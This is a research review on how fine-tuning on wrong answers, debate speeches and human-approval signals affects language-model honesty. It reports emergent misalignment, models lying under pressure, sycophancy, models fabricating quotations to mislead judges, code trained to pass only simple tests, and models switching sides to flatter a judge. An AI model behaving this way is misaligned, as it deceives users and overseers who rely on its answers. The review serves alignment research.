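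The concern goes back to *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the replies didn't mention the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the rate of such answers at 20% on ordinary test questions and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. This spread from narrow bad examples to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear in a copy trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same flawed code when the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security.

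Training a model on false advice in one field can also make it give harmful advice in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which matters for debate because people defending wrong answers try to sound plausible.

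### Honesty after training on wrong answers

Telling someone to rob a bank is bad advice but not a lie, so these results don't show whether the models became dishonest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned three open models on synthetic questions and answers about code, mathematics, medicine, finance and law. Each field had a version with correct answers, one with subtle errors and one with severe errors. The training rewarded only imitation, and nobody scored the answers for persuasiveness.

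The main test was MASK, which compares a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure. In one example, the prompt includes the fact that a product is under investigation for harmful substances, but the model tells a customer that the product is perfectly healthy. The table gives honesty scores out of 100 on questions that supply the fact in the prompt.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
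|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8 | 58.8 | 32.1 |
| Finance, correct | 49.3 | 64.2 | 39.1 |
| Finance, subtle errors | 21.2 | 24.1 | 20.8 |
| Finance, severe errors | 15.0 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Law, correct | 52.6 | 65.7 | 39.1 |
| Law, subtle errors | 20.1 | 26.6 | 8.4 |
| Law, severe errors | 11.7 | 16.8 | 9.5 |

Fine-tuning on correct answers about finance and law left the models slightly more honest than before. Fine-tuning on wrong answers lowered their honesty scores by at least 18 points compared with correct ones, and the models lied more in situations unrelated to finance or law.

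Other results are less clear. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43 after training on secure code and 53 after training on insecure code. On MASK's disinformation questions, Qwen3-32B scored 37 after training on correct mathematics and 88 after training on severely wrong mathematics, so the bad data made it look much more honest. This may be because a model trained on falsehoods also answers the neutral question falsely, and then its false statement under pressure no longer counts as a lie.

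Hu and colleagues then mixed small amounts of wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. When the wrong answers made up 1%, or about 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by a quarter, from 59 to about 44. That was more than 30% lower than the score of a copy trained only on the clean examples. Llama was less sensitive. Clean examples alone raised its score from 48 to 63, and adding 1% wrong answers undid most of that gain, leaving it at 50, still slightly above where it started. With 20% wrong answers, its score was 34.

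Ordinary fine-tuning can also change these scores a lot. On MASK's questions about statistics, Llama's score fell from 71 to 29 after training on clean examples alone, and adding 1% wrong answers made no difference. A second test, DeceptionBench, checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning and belief. With 2% bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8%, but the test has only 180 questions, so the rise comes from about seven replies. The evidence that training on wrong answers can reduce honesty is good, but the 1% threshold depends heavily on the model and the test.

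A trainer might not notice the damage, because the contaminated models did about as well as the clean ones on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

### Biased users and larger models

Bad examples can also come from conversations that users rated highly. Hu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B play a therapist to simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for something harmful. One was an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wanted to start binge drinking again. Another model played the users and rated its satisfaction with each reply. They then fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 conversations with the highest ratings, much as someone training a debate model might keep only the speeches that persuaded a judge.

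Llama's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, and 36.5% when all were. The increase at 10%, which the paper emphasises, amounts to about five replies, so the larger increase when all users were biased is more convincing. With Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separately labelled good and bad examples, the rate rose less, to 32.2% when all users were biased.

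In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on four larger open models with 27 to 235 billion parameters. When 1% of the training data was wrong medical answers, Qwen3-235B's dishonesty rate on MASK was about 30 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning, and Seed-OSS-36B's was about 24 points higher. The baseline is the original model, so these increases include any effect of the clean examples. Subtle errors often raised dishonesty as much as severe ones. Training on the conversations that biased users preferred also raised dishonesty, again more with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than with KTO.

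Liu and colleagues tested whether cleaning the data would solve the problem. Dishonesty fell as they reduced the share of wrong answers from 50% to 1%, but it remained substantial. Deleting every debate speech that argues for a wrong answer would still leave the honest side's occasional fabrications, and these results suggest that even a small share of false material can matter.

### When the prompt asks for the falsehood

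In the experiments on wrong answers, the assistant misinformed someone who wanted the truth. A debater's prompt instead names the answer to defend, so training may teach the model to argue for a false answer when assigned one, without changing how it answers sincere questions. Betley and colleagues' control group supports this, since training on the same insecure code did little harm when the user had requested it.

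In 2025, two teams turned the idea into a training method, in papers that share the main title "Inoculation Prompting". The training examples include an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and the instruction is left out when people use the model. The method works because SFT changes a model most where the model gave the training text a low probability. A word with a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a word with a 10% probability adds 2.3. If the instruction makes the bad behaviour likely, training puts less pressure on the model to become worse in general.

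Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this with languages. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. When asked unrelated questions, the model then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" above the Spanish half of the training data, the model replied in French.

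A debate corpus resembles this mixture, with dishonest speeches in place of Spanish and honest ones in place of French, but it assigns a side for both kinds of speech. By the same logic, the model might adopt neither as its normal behaviour. That would limit the harm from the dishonest speeches, but it would keep the model from learning general honesty from the honest ones. A trainer who wanted only the honesty to generalise would have to attach the explanatory instruction only to the dishonest speeches.

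Tan and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour in three datasets, one of them the insecure code. However, the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. The instruction also had to describe the problem. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that only said the model wrote code for users did not.

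In the other paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) include a test on adversarial text written by people. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 24,000 ChangeMyView replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. During training, they added instructions asking for mean or harassing replies. Four of the five instructions they tried made the model less toxic when it was later prompted without them, and its replies became slightly more persuasive. This suggests that a model can learn to argue from people without picking up all their bad habits. But rudeness is easy to name and detect, and the researchers did not measure whether the replies were true.

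Wichers and colleagues also offer a rough formula for how far a trait spreads:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the training text − level the instruction already produces)

The constant k measures how well the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. In a small experiment with traits such as playfulness and empathy, k was usually close to 1.

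Suppose we score how misleading a text is from 0 to 100. A model's ordinary answers score 10, and the speeches for wrong answers in its training data score 60. If the model learned to imitate the speeches without being told to defend a wrong answer, its ordinary answers would rise to 60. If that instruction alone already brings the model to 50, training only has to close a gap of 10 points, and with k at 0.8 its ordinary answers rise by 8, to 18. If the instruction brings it only to 30, the gap is 30 points and its ordinary answers rise by 24, to 34. If the instruction took the model above 60, training on the speeches would make its ordinary answers less misleading.

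The method's inventors report that it is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on agreeing with users' wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Early results also suggested that the protection fades with longer training, possibly because the model comes to interpret the instruction differently.

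### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation prompting ties much of the bad behaviour to a context rather than removing it, and later tests showed that the context can be surprisingly broad.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. As in the original study, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could then bring the misbehaviour back.

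Their experiment with false answers is closer to debate. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers, under an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. When the instruction was present, misbehaviour still spread to other topics, where 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

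Training a model on text close to what it would have written reduced the problem. In tests with two other models, the problem grew as the training text became less likely under the model's own probabilities. Including reasoning that explained why the answer was deliberately wrong also helped. With such reasoning in the training data, DeepSeek-V3.1's misaligned answers under the original instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. These conditions may help explain why Anthropic got better results. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own outputs and reasons before answering.

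More recent work has looked at which cues bring the trained behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces internal activity similar to that of the original instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine the behaviour more cleanly by tying it to an invented word, but telling the trained model that it was in "quarantine mode" still increased misalignment, even without the word in the prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which tested a refined version of the method, the bad behaviour appeared most under prompts that had the same structure as the training instruction but did not request it. A model trained on debates might therefore start arguing like a debater whenever a prompt contains a passage, a question and two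 possible answers, even if the user wants a balanced assessment.

Mixing in ordinary data can hide the problem in the same way. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of helpful conversation and up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a coding format. Arnesen and colleagues also mixed ordinary instruction examples into their debate data, so aligned answers to ordinary questions would not have shown that their debater was safe in other settings.

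The low rates on standard questions don't contradict the drop in honesty that Hu and colleagues found with 1% bad data, because those questions mostly detect malice, while Hu and colleagues tested the model under pressure to lie. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and thirteen training datasets and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways.

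### How debate speeches differ from wrong answers

Assigning a side keeps dishonesty from spreading only to the extent that it makes the dishonest speech predictable. The instruction "Defend answer B" doesn't mention misleading anyone, and the instructions that failed in Tan and colleagues' tests didn't mention the bad behaviour either. A model that can tell from the story that B is wrong may still expect a misleading speech. But the New York students defended wrong answers much better than GPT-4 did, so by Wichers and colleagues' formula, their speeches would contain more deception than the instruction alone produces, and some of that extra deception would spread. Arnesen and colleagues' instructions also required evidence for every statement, which makes a misleading quotation more surprising to the model.

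Whether a human or a model wrote the text also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, note that models wrote all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They searched a million web documents for the kind of content that activates misaligned personas in a model, and found stories about villains, domination and harm. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Wang and colleagues likewise found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

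This is reassuring about human text, but less so about debate transcripts. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing made the difference. A debate speech replies to a prompt, so it shares that format even when a person wrote it. GPT-4 also wrote most of the speeches that Arnesen and colleagues used. Human speeches are probably less like what a model would write, and in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, an instruction was less effective at preventing spread when the text was unfamiliar to the model.

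The motive behind a falsehood may matter more than the falsehood. Tan and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by training models on statements of odd but harmless taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats unusual replies as signs of ill will and becomes more malicious in general. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity resembling a "toxic persona" in all their misaligned models, and could increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting it. A debater assigned a wrong answer has an innocent reason to defend it, like the programmer who wrote flawed code for a security class, and the judge expects one side to be wrong. Training on debate speeches should therefore be less likely to make a model generally malicious than training on false medical advice or on the openly malicious "evil persona" replies that Chang and colleagues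 used.

Dishonesty could still spread without malice, as it did in Chang and colleagues' persuasion experiment. Their training prompts had not told the model to take a side, however. Debate prompts do, so we should expect dishonesty to spread less. But many ordinary jobs also assign a side, such as a sales assistant who has to recommend the company's product or a press officer who has to defend an employer, and MASK puts models in similar positions. If a model learned from debates to mislead only when assigned a position, it might answer neutral questions truthfully and still lie to customers about a product.

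## Sycophancy and human approval as the training signal

People also shape language models by rating answers, without writing any arguments. Models trained on these ratings can learn sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Debate training creates a similar incentive, because the debater's reward depends on a judge who may already have a view.

### How often agreement beat the truth

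*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had trained with human feedback. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

To find out whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of human-rated replies from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the equation

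P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature. The equation predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but the raters favored it only modestly, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. They also favored truthful replies.

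In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained on human and AI judgements, scored a sycophantic reply higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic reply had an advantage, though, because it was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

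Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections to the sycophantic replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the sycophantic replies did not flatter them. They also could not look anything up. Their mistakes probably came from failing to recognise a well-written falsehood, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

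### How training can amplify a small bonus

Even a small bonus for agreement can have a large effect once a model trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this formally. Its argument, as summarised in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), is that if agreeing with the user already tends to earn a higher reward, training strengthens that link.

The standard formula for RLHF shows how. If training maximises reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is

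new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every endorsement scores 0.5 more than every correction. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e², or about 7.4. The model then endorses the mistake 65% of the time.

The same formula reduces sycophancy if corrections score higher, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. When they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes.

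The researchers also measured the effect of the reward model's errors. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and used the reward model to pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies picked this way were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those picked by a perfect selector.

### Debate arguments followed by training on approval

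Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate study, then trained it with predicted human approval as the reward. Unlike Arnesen and colleagues' debater, this model chose its own answer to each question and argued for it without an opponent. Wen and colleagues don't say whether the 531 examples included arguments for wrong answers.

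Wen and colleagues then applied RLHF with one of two reward models. One predicted people's verdicts on arguments from Khan and colleagues' experiments. The other was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. They also trained a programming model, rewarding it when its code passed the two simplest tests, because people in their pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

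Thirty-five experienced readers, hired to test how the training affected people, judged answers to the reading questions. Each reader had three minutes with the story, the question and the model's argument. Ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
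|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges' verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. With the first reward model, people were wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

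Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and drifted into defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for whichever answer it had chosen. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the human reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. A detector that almost perfectly identified bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on code from the RLHF-trained programming model.

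The model invented evidence even before RLHF, when it had been trained only to imitate the debate arguments. It could not have learned this directly from the New York students' arguments, because software had checked their quotations.

#### A problem with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported a likely reason for the made-up quotations. The training code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text. A model that has learned to quote from a story but is given only a tenth of it will tend to make quotations up.

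The reward models weren't given the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model being trained also lacked the information to find the truth, so it could only learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

Wen's team said they had deliberately limited what the reward model could see, because Khan and colleagues' judges hadn't seen the story either. But Wen's team had removed two safeguards that those judges had. The judges knew which quotations were genuine, and in debates they also heard from an opponent.

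Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could reason before answering. They also gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

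Their rerun covered one of the three settings, and no people judged the new arguments. The corrected model might still have become better at defending the 28% of answers that it got wrong. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence of what models learn from approval when nobody can check the facts, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

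### Sycophancy before any ratings

Newer studies suggest that ratings are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference training. Across three tests and three models, the SFT version scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the version after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

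On questions of opinion, the models agreed with the user about 72% of the time before SFT and 80% to 92% after it. However, on a test of whether models dropped correct answers when users objected, scores fell from 59–78% to 51–61%. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, instead found that this behaviour was largely absent from their 13 models before SFT and present in every version after it. The two teams may have measured different things, because models that have only learned to predict text are hard to test in conversation, and Yang and colleagues had to discard replies in which these models made up further questions.

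If imitation can teach sycophancy, the text a model imitates matters as much as the ratings. Every speaker in a debate has to oppose someone, so debate speeches contain little agreement, and training on them might make a model less willing to yield. None of these studies tested that.

The human ratings also look less harmful than they did in 2023. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. It took into account whether the user's claim was valid, which Sharma and colleagues' measure of agreement had not done. The preferred replies were only somewhat more validating, ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing was appropriate.

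Users' approval may still be a worse training signal than an outsider's. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

### Choosing a side to please the judge

Most debate experiments assign the sides, so they can't show whether a model would flatter its judge. An earlier study by the team that compared human and AI judges comes closest to testing this. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let four models choose their sides on questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. The models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) received no training for the task.

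The team asked each model every question five times and then rephrased it. They kept the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge likely to hold the opposite view, and had the model pick a side. For example, when a model had put duty above retribution, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

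All four models often abandoned their earlier answer when they read about such a judge. They rarely did so when the prompt gave the same goal but left out the judge's views. The simplest standard of honest debate is to argue for the answer one believes, and the models often failed to meet it once they knew what the judge wanted to hear. But the instructions made winning the goal, so the result doesn't show that the models would flatter someone who asked for their opinion.

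#### Whether belief helped them win

Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four debaters won more often when they defended what they believed, and the same was true in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another explanation for the result is that some positions are easier to defend, whatever the speaker believes. One question, for example, was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. The models seem to have agreed on many questions like this, so the side a model believed was often the easier one to defend. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably had its own opinions too. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, regardless of who was debating. A better test would use questions on which two models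 disagree, so that each debater believes the side it defends.

The judge that decided the debates also didn't play the character described to the debaters. It had instructions to be objective, so the experiment shows that models try to please a judge but not whether doing so works.

#### Better arguments for the side they rejected

Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These arguments also attacked the opponent more. The researchers suggest that models, like people, may argue more elaborately when defending something they don't believe. An unpopular position may also need more explicit support than an obvious one.

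Either way, these ratings would be a poor filter for training data. A trainer who kept only the highest-rated speeches would tend to keep ones the model didn't believe, even though those were less likely to win.

### What an opponent takes away

A simple model shows how an opponent changes the reward for flattery. Suppose a judge leans towards a wrong answer with strength b, the best case for that answer has strength f, and the best case for the true answer has strength t. When the judge hears both cases, the log-odds of a verdict for the wrong answer are b + f − t.

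A lone consultant presents only one case. If it flatters the judge, the log-odds of success are b + f. If it argues for the truth, they are t − b. Flattery therefore earns more whenever

b > (t − f)/2

In a debate, the judge hears both cases, and the log-odds that the flattering side wins are b + f − t. Flattery now pays only when

b > t − f

Adding an opponent doubles the amount of bias that the truth can overcome. If b is 1.5, f is 1 and t is 3, a flattering consultant succeeds 92% of the time and an honest one 82%, so training on wins would teach flattery. In a debate, the flattering side would win 38% of the time, so training would favour the truth.

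The opponent doesn't change what the judge likes, so a judge with a strong enough bias still rewards flattery. The opponent also helps only if it argues for the other side. If debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues proposed, both might choose the one the judge prefers. Training could correct this only if one of them sometimes argued for the true answer and the evidence outweighed the judge's bias. On moral questions like those of Carro and colleagues, t may be hardly larger than f, in which case even a slight bias decides which side is rewarded.

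The models in that study did not consistently adjust to having an opponent. Claude and Gemini switched to the judge's side more often as consultants than as debaters, as this reasoning predicts, but the two OpenAI models did the reverse. All of these models were only guessing what would win, whereas a model in training would learn from the verdicts.

A judge can also favour whoever is speaking, regardless of their answer, as Arnesen and colleagues' judge did before they fine-tuned it. An opponent offsets this bias because the judge can't agree with both debaters. But the opponent may exploit the judge's other weaknesses, as the critics did in Google DeepMind's experiments.

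### Yielding to a user, judging between strangers

The same model can respond differently to an argument depending on who presents it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which two language models disagreed. They showed one model the other's answer, either as a user's objection or as one of two answers to compare side by side. The model's first answer was right in roughly half of the cases, and the other model's answer was right in the rest.

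The table gives averages over eight models. The third column is the second minus the first, so a higher number means the models were better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

| How the model saw the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| User objects with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
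| User asks "Are you sure?" and suggests the answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| Formal request to assess the answer, no reasoning | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| User says what the answer should be | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

The most effective challenge was a user simply stating what the answer should be, which led the models to give up three quarters of their correct answers. When the challenge included full reasoning, seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini, yielded more often to a user than they did as judges comparing the same arguments side by side. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80% of its correct answers to a user but only 43% as a judge.

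However, the models were not much better at identifying the right answer as judges. If exactly half of their first answers had been right, they would have been about 62% accurate after comparing the answers and 61% accurate after a user's full objection. Facing a user mainly made them more willing to switch, whether or not the objection was sound. This does more harm when a model is usually right. At the same switching rates, a model that began with the right answer in nine out of ten disagreements would finish 68% accurate as a judge but only 56% accurate after objections from a user.

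Debate uses the more reliable arrangement, because the judge compares two arguments from other speakers and has no user to please. The judge still abandoned nearly a third of its correct answers in this experiment, where the two sides could not reply to each other. Kim and Khashabi also found that higher-quality objections were more likely to succeed, so the models responded to substance as well as tone.

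### Training a model to hold its ground

If models yield too easily, a developer could train them to resist. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried this with six models. They first had GPT-4o write persuasive messages for false answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. The messages used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion over four rounds. After each round, the researchers asked the question again separately, so that a polite reply wouldn't count as a change of answer.

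They then fine-tuned each model on 400 cases in which a model had started with the right answer and been talked out of it. The training replies identified the persuasive tactics and kept to the correct answer. For comparison, the researchers tried prompting the model to maintain correct answers. The table shows how often the models avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | No defence | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
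|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning worked well for GPT-4o mini and Mistral, but the prompt alone had achieved most of the improvement. Fine-tuning barely helped either Llama model, and the prompt worked better for both. Training methods may explain some of these differences, since the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with a technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

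The resistance could also be fragile. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence with each answer, fine-tuned Mistral scored only 51.2%. They had expected stating confidence to strengthen the models' beliefs, as it can in people, but it made most models easier to persuade even before fine-tuning.

A high score in this test doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. The persuader was always wrong in the main results, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. Huang and colleagues did check that the fine-tuned models still knew most of the answers before anyone argued with them. Kim and Khashabi's experiment included both correct and incorrect challenges, and a similar test of the fine-tuned models would show whether they had learned to recognise bad arguments or just to ignore all arguments.

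The difference matters because a debate judge often starts out wrong or doesn't know which answer is right. If training made the judge ignore all arguments, debate could not improve the judge's accuracy, and honest debaters would gain nothing by presenting better evidence.
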